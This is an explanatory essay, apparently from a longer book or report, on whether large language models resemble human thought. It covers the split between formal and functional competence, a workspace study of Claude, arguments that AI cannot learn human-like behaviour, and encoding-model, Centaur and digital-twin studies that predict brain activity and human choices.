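*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes two abilities that people tend to judge together. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet is" is wrong. Functional competence is using language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and a sense of what other people think. Answering "If I lock my keys in the cabinet, how do I open it?" takes both.

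The distinction has good support from neuroscience. In brain scans, the language network responds strongly to sentences and hardly at all to sums or logic problems, which activate other areas. Brain damage gives stronger evidence, because it shows what people can do without an area. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on debates about whether these systems understand language, describes people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language after a stroke or other brain damage. Some can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what someone else believes. Adults can therefore think without much language, but this doesn't show that a child could learn to think equally well without it.

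Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional competence. They suggested that a model that uses language as people do might need separate machinery for each. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for such a division. The parts of the models that handled the two kinds of task overlapped little, but so did the parts that handled different formal tasks. In the brain, by contrast, one network handles most aspects of language.

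The description "good at language, poor at thought" is now out of date, though it was fair in 2023. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Mahowald and colleagues hadn't ruled out such progress. They said that functional tasks often required special fine-tuning or links to other software, and developers have since supplied both.

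Reasoning models make it harder to draw conclusions about machines from the evidence on brains, though they don't contradict that evidence. Human reasoning relies on areas outside the language network, whereas a reasoning model does much of its reasoning by writing out steps. Those steps may not accurately describe the model's calculation, just as people often misdescribe their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model, asked how it had added two numbers, gave an explanation that had little to do with the method it had used.

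### A workspace inside Claude

Some of a model's reasoning never appears in its text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this hidden reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly run without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

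Gurnee and colleagues started with the ability to report. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in a token's vector would alter the final vectors for that token and later ones. They averaged the answer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context.

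When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the list showed 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the text. They also replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model therefore relied on the pattern for deliberate answers but not for routine prediction.

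These patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. When the team suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The swapping and suppression experiments are the strongest part of the work, because a list of words alone might have shown only something that accompanied the reasoning without contributing to it.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that the company invited. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory and so have an obvious interest in the finding, call it a landmark. They used Claude to help with their first draft, but they also proposed some hard tests. In one, the model read a passage that clearly implied France and had to name some other country. Removing the early pattern for "France" made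 it fail about five times as often. It could still name France when asked, so the pattern seems to be needed specifically to hold back the obvious answer.

Claude's workspace differs from the brain's in several ways. Dehaene and Naccache expect the human workspace to depend on particular neurons with long fibres, but the patterns in Claude's are spread across units that also do other work. Claude's workspace seems to hold about six ideas at once, somewhat more than human working memory. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly, all or nothing. Claude shows something similar with ambiguous input, but Gurnee and colleagues aren't sure it is the same process.

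The study also doesn't show that the human brain has a workspace. It included no brain measurements, and not all neuroscientists accept the workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may both arrive at a workspace because it is a good solution to flexible reasoning. That's possible, but Claude isn't independent evidence for it, because Claude learned from text by people who hold ideas in mind and report them, and may have acquired the structure by learning to imitate them. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

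### The claim that human-like thought can't be learned

If a machine can pick up one human way of reasoning from text, it might seem able to pick up the rest. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have proved that this is infeasible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

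Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that a person might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a random choice is right 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situations get more complex (as n grows), but not too fast. The engineer building it needn't succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that she can't meet even these very lenient requirements in a realistic amount of time.

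Their proof relies on an artificial puzzle that computer scientists already believed to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows impractically fast as the puzzle gets larger. The solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true; otherwise, the second would be. Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle is intractable, no such method exists.

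Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any human-like AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it properly.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, points out a gap in the argument. The puzzle's labels can follow almost any pattern, including ones designed to be unlearnable, and Dr Ingenia's method would have to work on all of them to solve the puzzle. But she only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves.

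He shows the problem with the proof by applying it to other tasks. It would also rule out machines learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, or to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they learned to do in 2012. Success also depends on a method's inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it finds easily. Convolutional networks suit images, and nobody has ruled out a method that suits human behaviour.

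Guerzhoy's reply seems right. The theorem shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can learn to behave like a person. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that a machine can. Even if the argument from the theorem worked, it wouldn't rule out emulation, because Dr Ingenia sees only behaviour, and someone building an emulation also has a scan of the brain.

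### LeCun's case and the measured record

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, has a different objection. He thinks human-level AI needs a world model, which predicts how the world will change, including as a result of the system's own actions, and that a system trained on text won't acquire a good enough one. In a 2022 paper he noted that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, apparently because the teenager already knows how objects move. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models.

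Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes this as a claim about learning. A large enough network could contain a world model, so the dispute is over whether it can learn one from text. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as a large model's training text. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason.

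There is also direct evidence that text can teach a model about something beyond text. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2024 study of a language model trained only on written chess moves. Its internal activity contained a map of the board and an estimate of a player's skill. Unlike spilled milk, however, chess has simple rules and a complete written record. LeCun gave a physical example in 2022, when he said that no language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this example correctly.

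Another of his arguments concerns errors. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

Reasoning models generally do better on hard problems when they write more, because they can notice a mistake and correct it. The formula assumes that errors are permanent, which isn't true of these models. Under that assumption, with e at one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

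The strongest argument for language models is that they have kept improving. As described earlier, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish doubles every few months, and Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has sped up. If the lack of a world model put a low limit on the tasks these systems can finish, we would expect the gains to be shrinking by now.

These measurements mostly cover computer work with answers that are easy to check, so they test LeCun's view least in the physical world, where he is most confident. They also provide little evidence about learning on the job. In METR's July test, AI systems working alone added little to a training program that people had already improved. A language model that can't drive could still qualify as an AGI under definitions limited to non-physical work, but keeping notes would not be enough to meet definitions that require lasting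 learning.

The dispute may also become partly about what counts as a language model. Developers already train their leading models on images as well as text, and some train related models on video and recordings of robots. If one of these models reached human level, LeCun could reasonably point out that it had learned from more than language, and its developers could reply that they had started from a language model.

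## How well language models predict brain activity and human choices

A language model's internal activity can help predict a person's brain activity as they read the same text. Researchers have also trained a language model to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments, and have used others to predict how particular people will answer a survey. All of these predictions can beat chance, but it is an open question how much we can learn from them about what brains and models have in common.

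### From a sentence to a score

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts recorded brain activity from some description of what the person read or heard. To build one from a language model, researchers go through five steps:

1. A person reads or listens to a few hundred sentences while a scanner records the brain. With fMRI, each sentence produces one number for each small block of brain tissue.
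2. The researchers run the same sentences through the language model and save its internal states at one layer. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that appears in many of these studies, gives 1,600 numbers for each token.
3. Using most of the sentences, they fit a regression. It finds a weight for each of the model's numbers, so that the weighted sum comes close to the response of one block of tissue.
4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.
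5. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach on such a noisy recording.

With 1,600 weights and only 384 sentences, an ordinary regression could fit the training responses perfectly, noise included. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² + λ Σ w_k²

Here y_i is the response to sentence i, x_i is the model's list of numbers for that sentence, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. Fitting the regression to the brain data doesn't change the language model.

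Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by checking how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the recording and the ceiling is 0.4, the model's score is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the same model accounts for 9% of all the variation in the recording and 0.09/0.16, or 56%, of the predictable variation.

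Scores above 100% are possible because the ceiling is only an estimate, based on how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. Those predictions are noisy, so a model may do slightly better.

### The first results

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models on three sets of recordings: fMRI of people reading short passages, electrode recordings taken directly from the brains of people reading single sentences, and fMRI of people listening to stories. GPT2-XL did best overall, reaching close to 100% of the ceiling on the first two sets and 32% on the third.

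Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while skill at other language tasks was unrelated to them. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Even models with random, untrained parameters scored well above chance, which they took as a sign that the transformer design suits the brain.

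The figure of nearly 100% is relative to low ceilings of 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the electrodes. A model that reached these ceilings accounted for about 10% and 3% of the variation in the recordings, respectively.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022), also linked the match between models and brains to prediction. The researchers recorded 102 people for two hours each as they read 400 separate sentences. They used both fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields and times activity far more precisely than fMRI. A model's similarity to the readers' brains depended mainly on how well it could predict words from context.

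In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that people predict words as they listen. Nine people with epilepsy and electrodes on the surface of their brains heard a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people guessed each of the transcript's 5,113 words in turn. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". They tended to guess a word correctly more often when GPT-2 gave it a higher probability (a correlation of 0.79).

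The patients' brain activity held information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before they heard it. When GPT-2's best guess was wrong, activity before the word matched the guess, and activity afterwards matched the word they heard. The early signal remained after several controls for the relationship between neighbouring words, which could produce a similar effect without any prediction. The result with wrong guesses also suggests prediction, but GPT-2 calculates its guess from the earlier words, so activity left over from those words could explain part of the match.

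The team also compared GPT-2 with fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same wherever a word appears. "Shot" has the same fixed vector in a bar as on a basketball court, but GPT-2's internal state for it changes with the context. GPT-2 reliably predicted activity at 208 electrodes on the left side of the brain, including 71 where fixed vectors had failed. The predictions became much worse when Goldstein and colleagues swapped GPT-2's states between different appearances of the same word. So context seems to matter, although the swap also removes any information about when in the podcast the word came.

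Even if people do predict words, the models may fit their brains for a different reason. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests that in learning to predict words, a model also learns features of language that are useful for many purposes, and that a brain might use similar features without having learned them by prediction.

In *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues tested whether they could use an encoding model to control brain activity. Five people each read 1,000 six-word sentences in random order, and the team averaged their responses into one number per sentence. They fitted an encoding model to those numbers and used it to pick new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak activity in the language network. The sentences had the predicted effect in new participants.

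This is a harder test than predicting held-out sentences from the same experiment, because the team committed in advance to sentences at the extremes. Two important factors in the strength of the response were how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, so a much simpler model that measured only those two things might have picked many of the same sentences.

### A higher score with no language in it

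In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the three sets of recordings from 2021 and found that earlier teams had picked the test sentences at random. This was a problem because most test sentences came from a passage whose other sentences were in the training data.

Suppose the brain responses to a four-sentence passage are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3, and the third is held out. Averaging the responses to the second and fourth sentences gives 1.25, which is a good guess because fMRI signals change slowly. Making this guess requires no knowledge of what the sentences mean.

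To measure how much this mattered, the team built a model that contained only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage. With random splits, it scored higher than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL predicted in the first of the two reading experiments, and 62.7% in the second. When the team kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers by their similarity to the brain nearly reversed.

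The second part of the criticism applies even when the split is sound. With whole passages held out, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for practically everything that an untrained GPT2-XL predicted. An untrained model can represent length by accident. The outputs of its first-layer units are positive on average, so summing them over all tokens gives a larger total for a longer sentence. This finding removes most of the reason to think that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

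The trained model did only slightly better, accounting on its own for about 3% of the variation in one reading experiment and 4% in the other. Length and position explained 39% and 61% of the variation the model accounted for. Adding fixed word vectors raised these shares to 81% and 90%, and adding information about word senses and sentence structure raised them to 90% and 98%.

| Recordings | People and material | GPT2-XL's score in 2021 | What simple features explain of it, with sound splits |
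|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 9 people read 384 sentences, 6 people read 243 | Close to 100% of the ceiling | Length, position and fixed word vectors explain 81% and 90% |
| Electrodes, reading | 5 people read 52 sentences of eight words | Close to 100% | The position of the word explains 82% |
| fMRI, listening | 5 people heard 8 stories | 32% | Nothing to explain, because GPT2-XL does no better than chance |

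The same group extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds* (Hadidi and colleagues, 2025). They found that position and the rate at which words arrive can predict brain activity about as well as trained language models do, and that such features fully account for the scores of untrained models.

One kind of simple feature is more damaging than the other. If a model predicts brain activity because it represents sentence length, the result is of no interest to anyone studying language. Fixed word vectors, however, represent what words mean, and understanding words is a large part of understanding language. Their success shows that a transformer's handling of context added little in these experiments, but it doesn't show that the match had nothing to do with language.

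Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets were small. They didn't analyse newer datasets with many hours of recordings from each person, where complex models may have a much larger advantage over simple features.

### How the score changes during training

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, with Schrimpf, who had led the 2021 study, as one of the senior authors, used a stricter test. They held out whole topics or stories and checked that scores fell when the model received random tokens instead of the text. On the passage-reading data, holding out topics halved the raw scores of trained models. Untrained models still scored about half as much as trained ones.

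They then followed eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on 300 billion tokens. For the first 128 million tokens, brain scores stayed close to those of an untrained model. The scores then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. After that, they stayed roughly level or declined.

The team compared this curve with formal and functional competence, the two abilities that Mahowald and colleagues had separated. They measured formal competence by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in closely matched pairs, and functional competence with six tests of science knowledge, common sense and social reasoning. Formal competence rose early and levelled off, much like the brain scores, while functional competence kept improving and followed the brain scores significantly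 less closely.

This fits the evidence that the brain's language network does little general reasoning. But any ability that improves only during a model's first few billion training tokens would follow the same curve. Knowledge of word meanings could be one such ability, and Feghhi and colleagues found that fixed word vectors explain much of the score. The timing alone can't show whether grammar or vocabulary is responsible.

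*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure. As a language model trains, it comes to predict the left side of the brain, where the language network usually lies, better than the right. In two languages, this difference followed the model's formal competence more closely than its functional competence. Sentence length is unlikely to explain the change, since the sentences stay the same while the model trains.

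The claim that the brain is optimised for prediction has less support. Brain scores and next-word prediction improved together only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. After that, the models kept improving at prediction without a matching gain in brain scores. How unlikely the models rated each word also stopped tracking how long people spend reading it, probably because the models had become better than people at guessing words. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) had already found that a model's skill at prediction was a poor guide to its brain score, though training raised the scores of every type of model it tested.

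Researchers still disagree about whether larger models predict brain activity better. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no advantage for larger models when they took the same number of units, 128, from each. They argue that larger models had looked better because the regression had more numbers to work with. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* used different recordings and found that larger models do match brain activity better.

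Average scores can also obscure large differences between individual results. The table shows the scores of SmolLM2-360M, a small model that the team tested after 4 trillion tokens of training. Its average score was 54% of the ceiling. The last column lists each score multiplied by its ceiling.

| Recordings | Ceiling | Score relative to the ceiling | Approximate correlation with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
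| fMRI, reading passages | 0.086 and 0.144 | 105% | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Electrodes, reading | 0.222 | 82% | 0.18 |
| fMRI, reading single sentences | 0.559 | 63% | 0.35 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.178 | 13% | 0.02 |
| fMRI, listening to other stories | 0.181 | 5% | 0.01 |

In the first row, the model exceeds the ceiling but accounts for only about 1% or 2% of the variation. The third row's score is lower but much more impressive. It comes from Tuckute's experiment, which presented six-word sentences in random order, so sentence length and position in a passage can't explain the score.

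*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) tested whether the match depends on language at all by running the same scoring method on three similar transformers whose training data was not ordinary human language. It concluded that the match is specific to models of human language. Some models still scored well when explicit information about word position was removed, but this doesn't fully rule out position as an explanation for the match, because a model can infer it from the text.

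*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than a comparison set trained without removing the match to the brain. In many cases, training a model to predict brain activity better improved its results. Because the study altered the models directly, it provides better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that the features shared with brain recordings are useful for language. It doesn't show whether those features are grammar, word meanings or something else.

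Given this criticism, the evidence supports a smaller claim than the one made in 2021. Trained language models contain information that predicts how the brain's language network responds to new sentences, and training on language adds to that information. The models fall far short of explaining everything the network does, and there is little reason left to credit the transformer design or next-word prediction in particular.

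### Meta's models of people watching films

Language models are now also components of larger encoding models. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses to videos. The model runs each video through three existing AI models, for text, sound and pictures, and a transformer learns to combine their internal states. It won Algonauts 2025, a competition to predict brain responses, by a significant margin. With only one kind of input, it could predict activity in the matching brain areas, such as visual areas from pictures, but the full version did better in areas that combine information from several senses.

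*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the released model has a billion parameters and was trained on more than 500 hours of fMRI from over 700 people. A second version, TRIBE v2, can predict an average person's response without a recording of that person. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) used it to produce artificial recordings for still pictures by turning each picture into a motionless three-second video. TRIBE v2 had never trained on such videos, so the artificial recordings need checking against real ones.

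A model that predicts brain activity well doesn't necessarily predict what people do. The YouTube study calculated the overall strength of TRIBE's predicted brain response for each second of the first minute of each video, but this didn't predict which moments viewers rewatched. A single number for the whole cortex is a crude measure, so the failure may be due more to the measure than to TRIBE.

TRIBE also provides only weak evidence that language models resemble brains. Its transformer learns from hundreds of hours of brain recordings to predict brain responses from the other models' internal states. TRIBE's success may therefore come partly from this training rather than from any existing similarity between the models and brains.

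### Predicting choices with Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues took a similar approach to behaviour. In *Centaur* (2024), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, they collected over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote each experiment out as text. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices.

The fine-tuning method leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the method uses

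W + BA

where B and A are long, thin tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192, which has 67 million entries, a B and an A that are eight entries wide have only about 131,000 between them. Centaur therefore keeps nearly everything that Llama had learned from text.

Centaur predicts a choice from the instructions, what has happened so far and the person's earlier choices, giving a probability for each option. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. If Centaur gives a probability of 0.7 to the machine the person then picks, its error is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Guessing at random would give an error of about 0.69.

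Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed a task's story or structure, or moved to a new domain. In one test, they replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. The results on new kinds of task are the most interesting, because memorised answers couldn't explain them.

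Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well but dispute what this shows. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating matching behaviour as a sign that the model works like the mind, and recommends examining the training data closely. That data includes people's habits. Someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can learn to predict this without representing why the person prefers that machine. The prediction uses information from neighbouring choices, much as information from neighbouring sentences inflated the brain scores.

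In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested Centaur by removing the instructions or replacing them with misleading ones. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's original choices well. A person given different instructions would have behaved differently, so Centaur must have relied partly on other clues in the text.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, by Namazova and colleagues (2025), had Centaur play through whole experiments, building on its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. Centaur was good at predicting the next human choice, but its own behaviour diverged from people's in systematic ways. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could also recall far more digits than people can, whereas a model of human memory should have the same limits as human memory.

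Centaur may still be useful to psychologists, as a noise ceiling is to neuroscientists. If Centaur predicts people's choices in a task much better than a simple theory does, the theory is missing something predictable. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes work in which researchers repeatedly improved a readable model of one task until it predicted nearly as well as Centaur. They can then use the readable model to explain the choices.

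### Agents built from interviews

Centaur predicts how people in general behave, given their recent choices. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to predict how specific individuals behave. They interviewed 1,052 people at length about their lives and opinions. To create each person's "agent", they gave a language model that person's interview and told it to reply as the person would, without changing the model's parameters.

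The agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a later study that used similar agents. This score is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions two weeks later, and her agent matches 68% of her original answers, the agent scores 68/80, or 85%, although it gets nearly a third of the questions wrong.

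The interviews clearly help, since agents that had only people's demographic details did worse. But some of the answers may already be almost stated in the transcripts. For example, a woman who mentions that she sings in her church choir every Sunday has more or less answered a question about how often she attends services. Language models are known for reading well, so they could predict her answer without modeling how she thinks.

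Later tests have had weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies with real people and with agents built from a large amount of survey data about each of them. The agents' answers were about 75% accurate, no better than those of agents given only demographic details. Within each question, the correlation between the agents' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, though the extra personal data did improve it.

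An agent can easily have high accuracy and low correlation. Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and everyone chooses 4, 5 or 6. An agent that always answers 5 is off by at most one point out of a possible six, so it is at least 83% accurate for every person. But its answers don't capture the differences between people, which are the reason for building a separate agent for each person.

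For this reason, a test needs a simple alternative for comparison, as in the brain studies. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), for example, compares agents given people's earlier survey answers with agents given only demographic details, and checks both against those people's actual answers about retirement and other subjects. Other projects use agents to explore questions that no survey has covered. *Conditional Endorsement*, for instance, simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. Such results are hard to check without asking real people, which would make the agents unnecessary.

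### Why good predictions don't show a shared mechanism

The agents built from interviews and the language model trained on a diary can match what a person would say without reproducing what made the person say it. A tide table is similar. People can make one by fitting a sum of regular waves to past measurements, and it can predict the depth of a harbour months ahead, to within a few centimetres on a calm day. But the table doesn't simulate the water, and someone who wanted to know why the tide rises would learn little from the fitted numbers.

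A further problem with encoding models is that the regression, which fits separate weights for each block of tissue, can use any feature that varies with the brain's response. This is how a model based only on sentence order could predict brain responses better than GPT2-XL. The digital sphinx, which combined a fly's body with a worm's nervous system, walked for a similar reason.

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* compared the order of processing as well as its content. It found that the sequence of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponded to the sequence of activity over time in Broca's area, part of the language network in the frontal lobe. Such a match is less likely to be accidental than a high overall score. But later layers generally include more of the context, and so would later activity in any system that takes time to combine words. The brain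 could be combining them with loops, whereas a transformer uses successive layers.

Several of the researchers who report these matches don't claim that language models work the same way as the brain. Goldstein and colleagues write that the brain and GPT-2 share principles but process words through different internal mechanisms. Mahowald and colleagues don't claim a one-to-one correspondence, and note that language models also learn things no human language system needs, such as when a line of text will end.

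To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to disrupt it. In earlier work, AlKhamissi and colleagues found units in language models that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, the same test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. Switching those units off damaged the models' language much more than switching off random ones, a little like aphasia after a stroke. This shows that both systems have parts that language depends on. To show that the parts work alike, a model would have to predict which errors follow from damage to a particular piece of cortex, and nobody yet knows which units in a transformer should correspond to that piece.
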